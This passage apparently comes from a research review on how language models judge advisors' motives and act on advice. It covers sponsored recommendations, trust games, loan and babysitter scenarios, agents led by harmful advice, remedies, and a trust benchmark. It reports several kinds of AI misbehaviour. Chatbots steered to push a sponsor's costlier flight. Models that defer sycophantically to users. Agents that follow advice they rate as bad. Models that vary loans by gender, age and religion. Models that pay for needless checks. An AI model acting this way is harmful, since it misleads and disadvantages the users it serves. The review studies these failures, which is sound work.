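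The discount is small. The paper's estimates imply that the tag hurts a product about as much as a price increase of 9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 17% for GPT-4.1 and 13% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than a drop of 0.05 stars in its average rating. A small discount could still be right, since a company that pays for a prominent position may be selling a good toothpaste, and the models were also shown its price and reviews.

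The models' response to another tag, "Overall Pick", is harder to reconcile with careful attention to motives. This endorsement from the shopping platform raised the same 10% chance to 24.3%, 19.9% and 42.6% respectively. Allouah and colleagues note that many platform operators earn commissions from sellers, so the platform may also have a stake in the sale. The models may have learned to distrust the word "Sponsored" without accounting for who else profits from a recommendation. Or they may reasonably have assumed that a platform wants satisfied customers and uses its sales data to choose well. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't vary the platform's incentives.

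Agents can also fail to respond to an advertisement because they never noticed it. Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, put banners, videos and other advertisements on a copy of a news website. The agents never scrolled beyond two screens of the page, and the only banners they clicked had text labels or buttons that software could read. An agent that ignores a purely visual advertisement may therefore have formed no judgment of the advertiser, even if it looks sceptical. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the whole sponsor message in the prompt.

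In several recent studies of sponsored recommendations, the model is the advisor rather than the judge of one. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier test in which a chatbot's standing instructions hint that it should favour a sponsor's flight, at roughly twice the price of the alternative. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the figure fell to 1.0%. A short request can evidently change a model's behaviour far more than the steering prompt changed the YouTube correlations. But in the flight test the conflict of interest is the chatbot's own, and the request gives it a different task. Neither version of the test requires the model to decide how much less to believe a recommendation because someone else was paid to make it.

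## Does a judgment about a person carry over to a different situation?

In the vignettes and the sponsored messages, a model learns about an advisor and judges his recommendation in the same situation. But people often learn about someone's motives in one setting and use that knowledge in another. If a colleague claims every expense he can get away with, you might doubt him when he recommends an estate agent who pays for referrals, even if you have never heard him recommend anything before.

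In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether several recent open and closed models can do something similar. The models predicted a player's choices in one game almost as accurately as people do. But their accuracy did not improve over the rounds, and unlike people, they failed to apply what they had seen of the player to a different game. How much evidence this gives about reading motives depends on how the two games work.

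### From one game to another

Van Baar et al. (2021) studied this kind of carry-over in 501 people. In the Social Prediction Game, a participant predicts whether a player will cooperate with an opponent or defect, then sees the player's choice. If both players cooperate, they receive 10 each, and if both defect, 5 each. If only one defects, the defector receives T and the cooperator receives S. T and S change on every trial, so no game repeats within a series of 16 trials.

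A greedy player wants the largest payoff, so he defects whenever T is above 10. A cautious player wants to avoid the smallest payoff, so he defects whenever S is below 5.

| | T below 10 | T above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| S above 5 | Both players cooperate | Greedy player defects, cautious player cooperates |
| S below 5 | Greedy player cooperates, cautious player defects | Both players defect |

In the Inspection Game, the participant employs the player she has been watching. The employee receives a wage unless the employer pays for an inspection and catches him shirking. A greedy employee shirks because that pays best if nobody checks, and a cautious one works because he might be caught. The employer should therefore pay more to inspect the greedy one. On average, people were willing to pay $20.10 to inspect the greedy employee and $15.11 to inspect the cautious one. Those who had predicted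 the player's choices better distinguished more between the two (r = 0.35).

This test is demanding because both players cooperate in exactly half of the 16 games, so a participant who remembers only how often each one cooperated has no reason to treat them differently as employees. She has to work out why each player cooperated in some games and not in others.

### Human accuracy without learning

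A model could predict players' choices about as accurately as people do without learning anything about the players. If it always assumed that a player was greedy, it would correctly predict all 16 of the greedy player's choices and 8 of the cautious player's 16, for an average accuracy of 75%. In one of the human experiments, participants correctly predicted 87% of the greedy player's choices and 56% of the cautious player's, an average of about 72%.

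People's average accuracy is therefore weak evidence of learning too. Their behaviour as employers is stronger evidence, and so is an eye-tracking experiment with the prediction game. Within the first few trials, participants began to look at T more, relative to S, when the player was greedy than when he was cautious.

Shrestha and colleagues found no comparable sign of learning in the models, which failed to recognise statistical patterns in the players' actions. A fixed assumption about how people behave would explain both the good average accuracy and the lack of improvement. However, a model that starts with the right assumption about a player has little room to improve, so flat accuracy is most informative when players don't behave as the model assumes. Confidence ratings would also help detect learning, because a model that was learning about a player should become more confident even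 if its predictions were correct from the start. In *Adolescents infer latent motives to build generalizable models of others’ behavior*, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each prediction.

If the models never worked out the player's motive, they had nothing to carry into the Inspection Game, so their failure there doesn't show that they couldn't use a motive they did know. Researchers could test this by telling the model that its employee is greedy and seeing whether it pays more to inspect him. If it did, the difficulty would lie in inferring motives from behaviour; otherwise, the model would be failing to see what greed implies for an employee. Neither outcome would support the broader suggestion by Shrestha and colleagues that language models may lack reasoning capabilities.

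### Being told about an opponent and working him out

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, ran a control of this kind with a much newer model, GPT-5.4, and a different game, repeated hide-and-seek with two options. The seeker wins a point by choosing the same option as the opponent and loses one otherwise, while the hider wins by choosing differently. The opponents are programs, so the researchers know exactly what each one believes about the other player and how likely it is to choose each option next.

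GPT-5.4 was much better at using information about the opponent than at working it out. Without help, it chose the best response to the opponent's likely move in 66.7% of 54 decisions, compared with 96.3% when the researchers told it what the opponent actually believed. Asking the model to state the opponent's beliefs didn't reliably improve its forecasts, and the beliefs it stated were less accurate than a constant guess. The 54 decisions come from only six matches, but the difference is large.

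A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed the same gap after training to forecast opponents' moves. Its forecasts typically missed the true probability by about 11 percentage points when it had a description of the opponent's type and settings, and by about 23 points on the same decisions when it didn't. Further training with the description left out of half the examples reduced the error, though forecasts for the simplest of the learning opponents got worse.

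The opponent's aim in hide-and-seek is always clear, so Xie and colleagues test knowledge of beliefs rather than motives. Their distinction still matters for the earlier results. High scores on the referral vignettes show that a model can use stated facts about an advisor and his bonus, but not that it could infer an advisor's selfishness from his behaviour.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a different version of the Inspection Game. The models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to their choices. GPT-5 earned an average of 26.6 points per round, which was not significantly different from what people earned. GPT-4.1 earned only 18.5, but reached 27.8 when prompted to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

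Higher earnings don't always come from better predictions, though. The same prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's earnings from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions of the employer were significantly worse than chance. Groups that changed their choice more often between rounds tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped Gemini partly by breaking up a repetitive pattern. In hide-and-seek, training on good moves improved Qwen's results against a familiar opponent, but its forecasts of that opponent remained less accurate than always making the same guess.

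Besides earning well, GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning in rock-paper-scissors to opponents of different sophistication, and it outperformed people. This is some evidence against the view that language models in general can't learn from another player's behaviour. It isn't evidence that a judgment about one player carries over to a different game, because the employer in the Inspection Game never reappeared as an opponent in rock-paper-scissors. Neither opponent had a hidden motive that would have helped predict its behaviour in the other game, either.

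### Loans, donations and babysitters

Another way to test generality is to ask for the same kind of judgment in many situations. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) had models read about a senior manager, a friend who wants a business loan, a friend founding a nonprofit, a trip instructor or a babysitter. The measure of trust depended on the situation. The models answered four questions about the manager, and in the other scenarios they chose the size of the loan, the size of a donation, the number of days on the trip or the number of hours with the child.

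Each description presented the person as high or low in each of three traits: competence, benevolence and integrity. Integrity here means keeping to principles that the other party shares. The descriptions also varied gender, age (20, 40 or 60) and religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim), which makes 144 combinations. Five models judged every combination 12 times in each situation, or 43,200 runs in total. About 1,000 people also each judged one person in one situation.

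After expressing its trust, the model filled in a questionnaire about the person's traits in the same conversation. The table shows how closely the trait ratings correlated with trust, in the order competence / benevolence / integrity. Lerman and Dover used several versions of Google's models but labelled them inconsistently, so two columns are labelled only Flash and Pro.

| Situation | GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro | People |
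|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 0.64 / 0.35 / 0.64 | 0.64 / 0.63 / 0.75 | 0.60 / 0.51 / 0.75 | 0.51 / 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.45 / 0.35 / 0.74 | 0.68 / 0.53 / 0.73 |
| Loan | 0.61 / 0.13 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.12 / 0.44 | 0.60 / 0.02 / 0.25 | 0.57 / 0.41 / 0.59 | 0.36 / 0.23 / 0.35 | 0.18 / 0.01 / 0.11 |
| Donation | 0.27 / 0.21 / 0.27 | 0.19 / 0.04 / 0.09 | 0.37 / 0.15 / 0.31 | 0.19 / 0.13 / 0.16 | 0.30 / 0.34 / 0.36 | 0.02 / −0.05 / 0.02 |
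| Trip | 0.52 / 0.40 / 0.46 | 0.61 / 0.55 / 0.70 | 0.52 / 0.36 / 0.50 | 0.40 / 0.32 / 0.47 | 0.40 / 0.25 / 0.39 | 0.47 / 0.42 / 0.45 |
| Babysitter | 0.83 / 0.51 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.72 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 0.52 / 0.79 | 0.48 / 0.37 / 0.43 |

Higher ratings on all three traits usually went with more trust, in both models and people. The manager questionnaire comes from well-known research on trust, so models might have learned the expected pattern from the literature. Lerman and Dover added the other four situations partly for this reason, and higher ratings generally went with more trust there too.

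The weight of each trait changes between situations. GPT-5's benevolence ratings correlate at 0.51 with babysitting hours but only 0.13 with loans, and people's ratings show a similar drop. This need not be inconsistent, since kindness matters more for babysitting than for repaying a loan. A model that gave each trait the same weight in every situation would look more consistent but would probably judge worse.

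People's correlations are especially low in scenarios involving money. Lerman and Dover describe the models as more rigid and people as more sensitive to context. But each person named only one amount, and people differ widely on how large an ordinary business loan is. Some of the models' apparent rigidity may therefore come from comparing many people with repeated runs of one model.

### Do people discount kindness when lending money?

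Lerman and Dover also report that people often penalise benevolence in financial settings, while models generally treat it as a strong positive cue. Their regressions, which estimate each trait's effect with the others held constant, only partly support this contrast.

For loans, an extra point of benevolence on the five-point scale lowered the amount people offered by about $7,500. Three of the five models' offers also fell, but by less: about $5,600 for o3-mini, $1,900 for GPT-5 and $500 for GPT-4o mini. All four effects are statistically significant. Neither Gemini model showed a significant effect.

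The contrast is clearer for donations. An extra point of benevolence raised the donation by $44 for GPT-5, $64 for Gemini Flash and $83 for Gemini Pro. For people, the estimated effect was a reduction of $809, but it wasn't significantly different from zero. Neither GPT-4o mini nor o3-mini showed a significant effect.

Even the human result for loans is fragile. People's ratings of a borrower's benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.87, so very few of the roughly 200 participants saw a borrower as kind but dishonest, or the reverse. The regression's separate estimates for the two traits depend on those few. On its own, benevolence was almost unrelated to the amounts people offered.

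The word also means something different here from λ in the rational model, which concerns only the listener. In the loan questionnaire, it covers the borrower's concern for employees and customers, and none of the questions is specifically about the lender. A borrower who would go out of his way to help his staff might well be a worse credit risk. Someone could therefore lend him less without doubting his motives, so we can't infer from the people's discount, or the models' smaller one, how they would treat a recommendation from him.

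### When the same person gets a different loan

The demographic effects are harder to defend as good judgment. With trait ratings held constant in the loan regressions, all five models offered men $1,900 to $7,700 more than women, and 60-year-olds $10,800 to $34,700 more than 20-year-olds. Because the regressions already control for rated competence, experience is a weaker argument for lending more to older people.

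Four of the five models offered Jewish borrowers significantly more than Christian ones, although religion should be irrelevant. For o3-mini, the difference was $13,900, nearly as much as it added for one extra point of competence. GPT-5 offered Muslim borrowers $6,200 less than Christian ones, and GPT-4o mini offered them $5,000 less. But in the babysitter situation, religion made no significant difference for four of the models, including GPT-5 and o3-mini.

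o3-mini seems to use some associations only when money is involved, so its judgment of a person may not carry over to other situations. If it judged people only by their character, their religion would not matter for a loan or for childcare. People showed no significant demographic effects in the loan task, but with about 200 participants, the study could easily have missed effects as large as some of the models'.

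The researchers set each trait high or low, but the regressions behind all of these estimates use the model's own later ratings as predictors instead. A model that had just offered a large loan might rate the borrower highly to be consistent with that offer. Lerman and Dover acknowledge that collecting the trust decisions and the ratings in one session could inflate the results. Regressing trust on the assigned levels would avoid this problem.

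Even a perfect version of this study would measure whether judgments are consistent across situations, not whether the model carries over a motive it has learned about a person. Each run introduces a new person and describes her character, so the model never has to recall how someone behaved elsewhere. A transfer test could describe how a babysitter treated a child and the child's parents, then later have the babysitter ask for a loan, without restating what she is like.

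### How much would a model send to a stranger?

Economists often measure trust with money. In the trust game, a sender decides how much of, say, $10 to give a receiver. The experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver chooses how much to return. A sender who expects a selfish receiver should keep everything, but people typically send about half, as Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) note in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*.

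In their experiment, language models played ten rounds as the sender. The receiver was a program that returned none, half or all of the tripled amount. The researchers also gave the sender an objective, such as maximising profit or seeking risk, which strongly affected some models. When told to maximise profit, o1-mini earned 67% of the maximum with the receiver that returned half and 33% with the one that returned everything. A sender that keeps all its money earns the same percentages, $100 out of a possible $150 or $300. When told to seek risk, o3-mini earned the maximum with both of these receivers and nothing with the one that returned nothing, as it would by sending all its money every round.

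DeepSeek-R1 adjusted to the receiver much better. With the profit objective, it earned 93% of the maximum from receivers who returned none of the money, 90% from those who returned half and 75% from those who returned all of it. Its written reasoning included sending a small amount in early rounds to find out what the receiver would do. A sender who never sends anything cannot find this out, so o1-mini may have done poorly more because it failed to experiment than because it misjudged the receiver. Instructions to reason step by step changed the behaviour of GPT-3.5 Turbo but made no significant difference to the newer models.

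Older models were also sensitive to the role they were asked to play. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard in late 2023 and early 2024. Telling the models to act as selfish or unselfish players affected the amounts they transferred more than the choice of model or the type of trust game did. Their reactions to their partner's actions looked largely random.

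A large transfer can mean that the sender expects a good return, likes risk or wants to be generous. None of these requires an opinion about whether the receiver would give honest advice. Researchers could separate belief from generosity by asking the model how much it expects to get back before it decides what to send. But the model could still expect a receiver to return money without believing his recommendation of a credit card, particularly if he earned a bonus for making it.

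### Is refusing to help someone always selfish?

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, asked 21 models to judge other people when the models' own money wasn't involved. In each of the 43,200 examples, one person either helps or refuses to help another. The examples vary the kind of help, such as money or food, and the people's names. Each prompt also states the model's existing opinion, good or bad, of the person who needs help. The model then judges whether the potential helper is good or bad.

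When the person in need had a good reputation, all the models except Llama 2 7B generally judged that helping was good and refusing was bad. The models disagreed when the person had a bad reputation, because someone who refuses to help may then be selfish or may be declining to reward bad behaviour.

Research on cooperation has names for the four consistent ways of judging these cases:

| Rule | Helping a bad person is | Refusing to help a bad person is |
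|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | good |
| Stern judging | bad | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad |

Most models fell between image scoring, which ignores the recipient's reputation, and simple standing. Within most families, the newer and larger models were closer to simple standing. Claude 3.5 Haiku stayed close to image scoring, and Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to stern judging. Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule. Two models given the same information about a refusal could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the person who refused.

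A single model's judgments could also vary with details that have little to do with motives. Nearly all the models' judgments changed with the gender and apparent cultural background of the people involved, and even more with the kind of help in question. Some of the variation by kind of help may be reasonable, since refusing someone food can be worse than refusing them money. Even so, a model's rule in one setting doesn't reliably predict its rule in another.

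These judgments come closer to motivational vigilance than sending money does, because the model has to interpret why someone acted. But it is told the recipient's reputation and judges the helper on one event. The helper doesn't return in another role, such as advisor or employee, where the model could use that judgment to predict their behaviour.

Pires and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts for a few of the models. When told that their judgments could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, every model tested moved towards image scoring. Asking the models to imagine themselves in the helper's place moved Phi-4 towards the lenient rule of simple standing, but moved Llama 3.1 8B towards shunning, the harshest of the four rules. An instruction to think about someone's intentions, like the steering prompt in the YouTube experiment, might therefore make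 one model more suspicious and another more forgiving.

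## Do models act on their own judgment of an advisor's advice?

In most of the experiments so far, a model rates an advisor, a product or someone's conduct, and nothing depends on the rating. But an agent that shops or edits software for a user has to decide whether to follow the advice it receives. *Under the Influence* (Robinson et al.) collected both ratings and actions from six models released in 2026.

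The models did three tasks. In web navigation (4 items), they had to click through web pages to find a safe download of a game demo, and failed if they installed a virus or ran out of moves. In online purchases (10 items), they had to pick the best deal from several second-hand listings, some of them too good to be true. In the code task (10 items), they had to choose which of four proposed changes they could add to a program without making it less secure.

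Each model made decisions alone, with a helpful advisor, and with a harmful advisor. GPT-5 played the advisor and wrote a sentence or two for each decision. It had the information it needed to point the model toward the right option or away from it, and was told to give reasons instead of just asking for trust. The harmful advice was plausible, and typically praised a worse option or raised doubts about the best one.

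| Task | Success alone | With harmful advice | With helpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Online purchases | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Code changes | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Average | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Harmful advice lowered success by 40.6 points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. With a harmful advisor, the models picked the best of four deals slightly less often than the 25% expected from choosing at random.

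How often models succeeded when working alone did not predict their resistance to harmful advice (r = .28, p = .25), but this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. If the correlation covers the eighteen pairs of model and task, which would fit the p-value, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The models' average success rates when working alone also range only from 67.2% to 74.4%, so there is little difference between models that could predict resistance.

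Resistance to harmful advice varied a lot between tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted it and chose the right code change 60% of the time, more often than any other model, but completed none of the four web tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash completed three of the four web tasks but found the best deal only 20% of the time. With only four web tasks, each one changes a model's score by 25 percentage points, so luck may explain part of the variation. Still, these results give no evidence that a model that resists bad advice in one task will resist it in another.

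### The earlier version with puzzles

These tasks come from the October 2026 version of the paper. The February version used only Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can get them permanently stuck. Five older models played ten puzzles, and each model also served as an advisor to all five.

That version scored vigilance from −1 to 1. A model gained a point when it solved a puzzle despite harmful advice, or when it solved a puzzle with helpful advice after failing it alone. It lost a point when it failed despite helpful advice, or when harmful advice made it fail a puzzle it could solve. The score excluded trials in which the advice could not have made a visible difference.

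GPT-5 solved every puzzle alone and Grok 4 Fast solved 98%, but with harmful advice GPT-5 scored 0.760 and Grok 4 Fast scored −0.520. This pair shows more clearly than the October correlation that a model can be good at a task and still be easy to mislead on it. The February version also counted tokens. Models generally used fewer with helpful advice, and more when they solved a puzzle despite harmful advice.

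The October version moves the Sokoban task to an appendix and repeats it with the six newer models. Harmful advice lowered their success by 20.0 points on average, about half as much as in the other tasks. It did not lower success for Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.8-27B. Unlike the February version, the October version also measures the models' own estimates of how good the recommended actions were.

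### Bad advice, correctly valued

Each model estimated the value of the action that the advisor wanted, from −1 for a plan that ends badly to 1 for one that reaches the goal. On average, the models gave −0.473 to the actions that harmful advice promoted and 0.537 to those that helpful advice promoted. The difference was significant for every model and every task.

Robinson and colleagues infer that the models follow harmful advice out of naive trust, not because they can't tell that the action is bad. Even without the value estimates, the success rates support the claim that the models can tell. A model that picks the right option when alone, and the wrong one when an advisor argues for it, was evidently able to choose well.

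"Naive trust" is harder to establish. In the value question, the model only has to evaluate one action, whereas in the task it has to think of questioning the advice without being prompted. The steering prompt created the same difficulty with the sponsored messages.

The question also leaves out motives, since a model can rate a suspicious download −0.6 without knowing that anyone recommended it. The task instructions leave them out too, describing the advice only as what "another player" thinks the model should do, with no payment or hint of rivalry. A model could therefore catch the harmful advisor only by noticing that the advice was bad, which is content-level vigilance. Even a model that weighed benevolence and incentives perfectly in the referral vignettes would have had no information about either to use here.

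It also matters whether the models read the advisor's reasons before estimating the value, which Robinson and colleagues don't make clear for the main comparison. In one of their remedies, the model estimates the value of the bare action without seeing the advisor's words. If the main comparison worked the same way, the models may have judged the action correctly, then changed their minds after reading a persuasive argument and acted on their new opinion. Researchers could check by asking for the value after the model has read the advice and just before it chooses. If the model gave a low value and still made the bad choice, it would be acting against its own judgment.

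The averages don't show whether a model followed the particular pieces of advice that it valued least, so they can't answer this question. Across models, how low a model values harmful actions seems only loosely related to whether it takes them. Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both succeeded 30.0% of the time with harmful advice, although Grok valued the harmful actions at −0.630 and Claude at only −0.165. Of the three tasks, web navigation had the lowest value for harmful actions (−0.619) and also the largest fall in success, though one bad click there can fail a whole item.

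### Ratings and bets

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) used a different design and also found a gap between stated trust and choices. They asked eight models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as recommending music or diagnosing heart disease. Every model's average rating was higher for the human expert, by 5 to 31 points.

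In six of the tasks, the same models then bet $100 on whether the human or the algorithm would make the better next prediction. They saw ten past predictions from each, along with the actual outcomes. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human was the better one in half of the trials. The models still bet on the algorithm more often than on the human in all six tasks, choosing it in up to 70% of trials. This bias disappeared when both predictors were algorithms with neutral names.

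The ratings and the bets don't strictly contradict each other. The rating question gave no track record, so a model could trust cardiologists in general and still prefer a particular algorithm to a particular cardiologist. Betting on an algorithm with the worse record is a mistake either way, but it may reflect a failure to count correct predictions more than hidden trust in algorithms. Psychologists have a similar problem with personality questionnaires, because people's descriptions of themselves can differ from what they do.

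This experiment used models from 2024. Bo and colleagues repeated it in January 2026 with newer models from the same companies, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The newer models bet on the better predictor more often, and their remaining preference for algorithms was only borderline statistically significant. Their ratings now slightly favoured algorithms, so the gap between stated trust and action had shrunk and partly reversed. The gap in one generation of models therefore doesn't reliably predict its size, or even its direction, in the next. Neither predictor had any reason to mislead, so the experiment didn't test how models respond to an advisor's motives.

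### Two remedies and the price of suspicion

Robinson and colleagues tried two ways of making models act on their apparent knowledge. One is a one-sentence warning that the recommendation may be helpful or manipulative, with an instruction to follow it only if the model believes it is correct.

The other, which they call a vigilance harness, separates the evaluation from the choice:

1. The model turns the advice into a concrete action, such as "go to page 28".
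2. In a separate query, it estimates the value of that action without seeing the advisor's argument.
3. The harness uses these values to keep a running estimate of how good the advisor is.
4. If the estimate is above a threshold, the harness follows the advice. Otherwise the model chooses as if it had no advisor. The researchers based the threshold on how often the model succeeds alone.

| | Success with harmful advice | Success with helpful advice |
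|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning sentence | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Vigilance harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |
| No advisor | 71.2% | 71.2% |

The harness recovers 36.4 points under harmful advice and the warning recovers 18.1, but under helpful advice they lower performance by 17.2 and 15.6 points. With the harness, a model does about as well as it would alone, whether the advisor is harmful or helpful, and keeps only 2.7 of the 19.9 points that a helpful advisor adds. Most of the protection therefore comes from reducing any advisor's influence, not from telling good advice from bad.

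Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common harmful advice is. In a rough calculation that treats the averages in the table as exact and counts every item equally, a model does best with no remedy if less than about 32% of advice is harmful. If more than about 39% is harmful, it does best by ignoring advisors completely. The harness is the best of the four options only between those two figures, and the warning is never the best.

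The averages come from a small set of items, so the exact percentages mean little. Installing a virus is also much worse than missing a bargain, which would justify suspicion at a lower rate of harmful advice. But the calculation does bear on the charge of naive trust. A model that expected most advisors to be honest would be right to follow them, and its instructions gave it no reason to expect otherwise. Its error would be failing to revise that expectation when the advice looked bad.

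Better calibration seems possible. The researchers also tried fixed thresholds, and the harness did well in two of the tasks with a threshold of 0.5. With helpful advice, it chose the right code change every time and the best deal 93.3% of the time, and with harmful advice it still succeeded in 55.0% and 58.3% of cases, respectively. If helpful and harmful advice were equally common, these success rates would beat both the researchers' own setting and working alone. The models' value estimates therefore contain enough information to use good advice while rejecting much of the bad.

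However, the same threshold did not transfer to web navigation, where it reduced success from the 79.2% that the models achieved alone to 45.8% with harmful advice and 33.3% with helpful advice. The models valued even the correct links at only 0.049 on average, perhaps because nearly every page looked dangerous.

The warning's effects were just as uneven across tasks and models. It raised success under harmful advice by 28.3 points in online purchases but by less than one point in the code task. For Qwen3.8-27B, it raised success by 35.0 points under harmful advice but lowered it by 31.7 points under helpful advice. For Grok 4.5, it barely changed success under harmful advice. In Sokoban, where the models valued harmful moves less negatively, the warning worked better than the harness. A similar warning in the February experiments had also affected models differently, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's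 overall vigilance score from 0.029 to 0.629 but DeepSeek-R1's only from 0.160 to 0.180.

### Do models just defer to whoever is talking to them?

A model that can identify bad advice but still follows it might have learned to defer to people. Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A habit of agreeing with users could then extend to anyone who offers an opinion.

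*Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) gives a related explanation of why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. Accommodation is the ordinary habit of accepting what a speaker takes for granted so that the conversation can go on. If a colleague says that her sister is visiting, you accept that she has a sister without questioning it. The same habit is dangerous when someone asks which herb to take in place of an antibiotic, because naming one sounds helpful but implies that a herb will work.

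Studies of medical conversations suggest that noticing a problem isn't enough to overcome this habit. *MedRedFlag* (2026) collected more than 1,100 health questions from Reddit that needed redirecting because answering them as asked would mean accepting a mistaken premise. Models often answered them as asked, even when they had detected the problem. This resembles the gap in the advice tasks, except that the mistaken party is the user, who presumably wants the right answer.

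In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (2026), users could persuade models to change their answers more easily on clear multiple-choice questions than on ambiguous diagnostic cases. If uncertainty were the only factor, we would expect the opposite, since it is reasonable to defer more when less sure. The format may be part of the reason, because multiple-choice questions list other answers the model can switch to.

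None of this shows that deference explains the results with harmful advisors. The advisor in those tasks was "another player", not the user, and the model's instructions did not ask it to please the advisor. Accommodation also fits the results poorly, because it concerns what a speaker leaves unsaid, while the advisor openly recommended an option and argued for it. The models may have found the arguments convincing, in which case who made them would hardly matter.

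Researchers could test whether models follow advice out of deference to the user by attributing the same advice, word for word, to the user, another player or a web page. Deference would be a good explanation if models followed the user much more often, but the persuasive text would be the likelier cause if they followed all three equally. Deference to a user would also need a different remedy from gullibility about strangers, because a user has the right to decide many things that a stranger does not.

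### Relying on partners who make mistakes

As the break-even calculation above shows, a good decision about advice depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort checking takes, as well as on how reliable the advisor is. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the best decision can be calculated exactly. It has 324 scenarios in 23 categories, including conflicting advice, delegation, alarms, contracts and the sharing of confidential information. In each scenario, a model makes three decisions in a row about whether to rely on a partner, check his work, help him or do without him.

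For any history h and action a, the expected total cost is

Q(h, a) = E[c | h, a] + Σ P(o | h, a) V(h, a, o)

Here c is the immediate cost, o is a possible next observation, the sum runs over all such observations, and V is the lowest expected cost from that point on. The best action has the lowest Q, so an action can be worth a higher immediate cost if it reveals something useful about the partner.

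In one scenario, a partner is either good at a type of job and succeeds 90% of the time, or weak at it and succeeds 30% of the time. The chance that he is good starts at 70%. The model gives him a small job and he succeeds.

1. By Bayes' rule, the chance that he is good rises to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.09) = 0.875.
2. A software change then has a 40% chance of resetting his ability to good or weak at random. The chance that he is good falls to 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725.
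3. He will therefore succeed at the final job of this type with probability 0.9 × 0.725 + 0.3 × 0.275 = 0.735.
4. A failure would cost 12, so delegating has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18. A guaranteed backup costs 3.50, so the model should delegate.

If the partner had failed at the small job, the expected cost of delegating would be 5.88, so the model should buy the backup. A job of another type comes in between, but its result should make no difference because the partner's abilities at the two types are independent.

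Chu and Huang tested seven models. The table shows how often each model made all three decisions optimally, how often it paid for a test when it should not have, and how it chose in seven matched pairs of scenarios that compare two ways of learning about a partner.

| Model | All three decisions optimal | Needless tests (of 32) | Learned from ordinary work (of 7) | Bought a useful audit (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
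| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 5 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 1 | 7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score shows that a current model can use evidence about a partner almost perfectly when the prompt states all the probabilities and costs. The other models were often too cautious. Of the 108 needless tests, 61 would have had no expected benefit even if free, because the results could not improve any later decision.

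The models were better at judging whether evidence should change their decision than at choosing the best decision. Chu and Huang also gave them 36 pairs of histories, and in most pairs the two histories differed only in what the model had learned about the partner. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about whether to change its decision in all 36 pairs, but both of its decisions were optimal in only 31. In one pair, the partner passes a quality check in one history and fails it in the other. The model should keep the standard contract after a pass and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash bought the performance contract after a pass and an even more protective one after a failure. The correlations in the referral vignettes would not reveal this kind of mistake.

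The models still made some wrong decisions when they were given the correct beliefs. In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang added the exact probabilities that follow from the evidence so far. GPT-6 Luna then corrected four of its mistakes but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six but made five new ones. The models had already made most of these decisions correctly, so there was little room for improvement, but the new mistakes suggest that part of the difficulty is in turning a belief into a decision.

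The benchmark provides limited evidence about trust. Each model went through each scenario only once, so the random variation between runs is unknown. The partners fail mostly through lack of ability, and the prompt gives their reliability as numbers, so a model can do well by calculating, without judging what a partner wants.

Chu and Huang report accuracy for each category but not correlations between categories, which would show whether a model that relies well on partners in one kind of task also does so in another. Their published counts allow a rough check on three groups of first decisions: which partner to test before one of them may be replaced, which partner to help, and whether to accept a higher immediate cost to learn about a partner. Across the seven models, the numbers of optimal decisions in these groups correlate at 0.75 to 0.80. With so few models, these correlations are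 barely distinguishable from chance, and they depend heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol coming first in all three groups and Claude Haiku 4.5 coming last or joint last. General mathematical ability could also explain them, since every group requires similar arithmetic.

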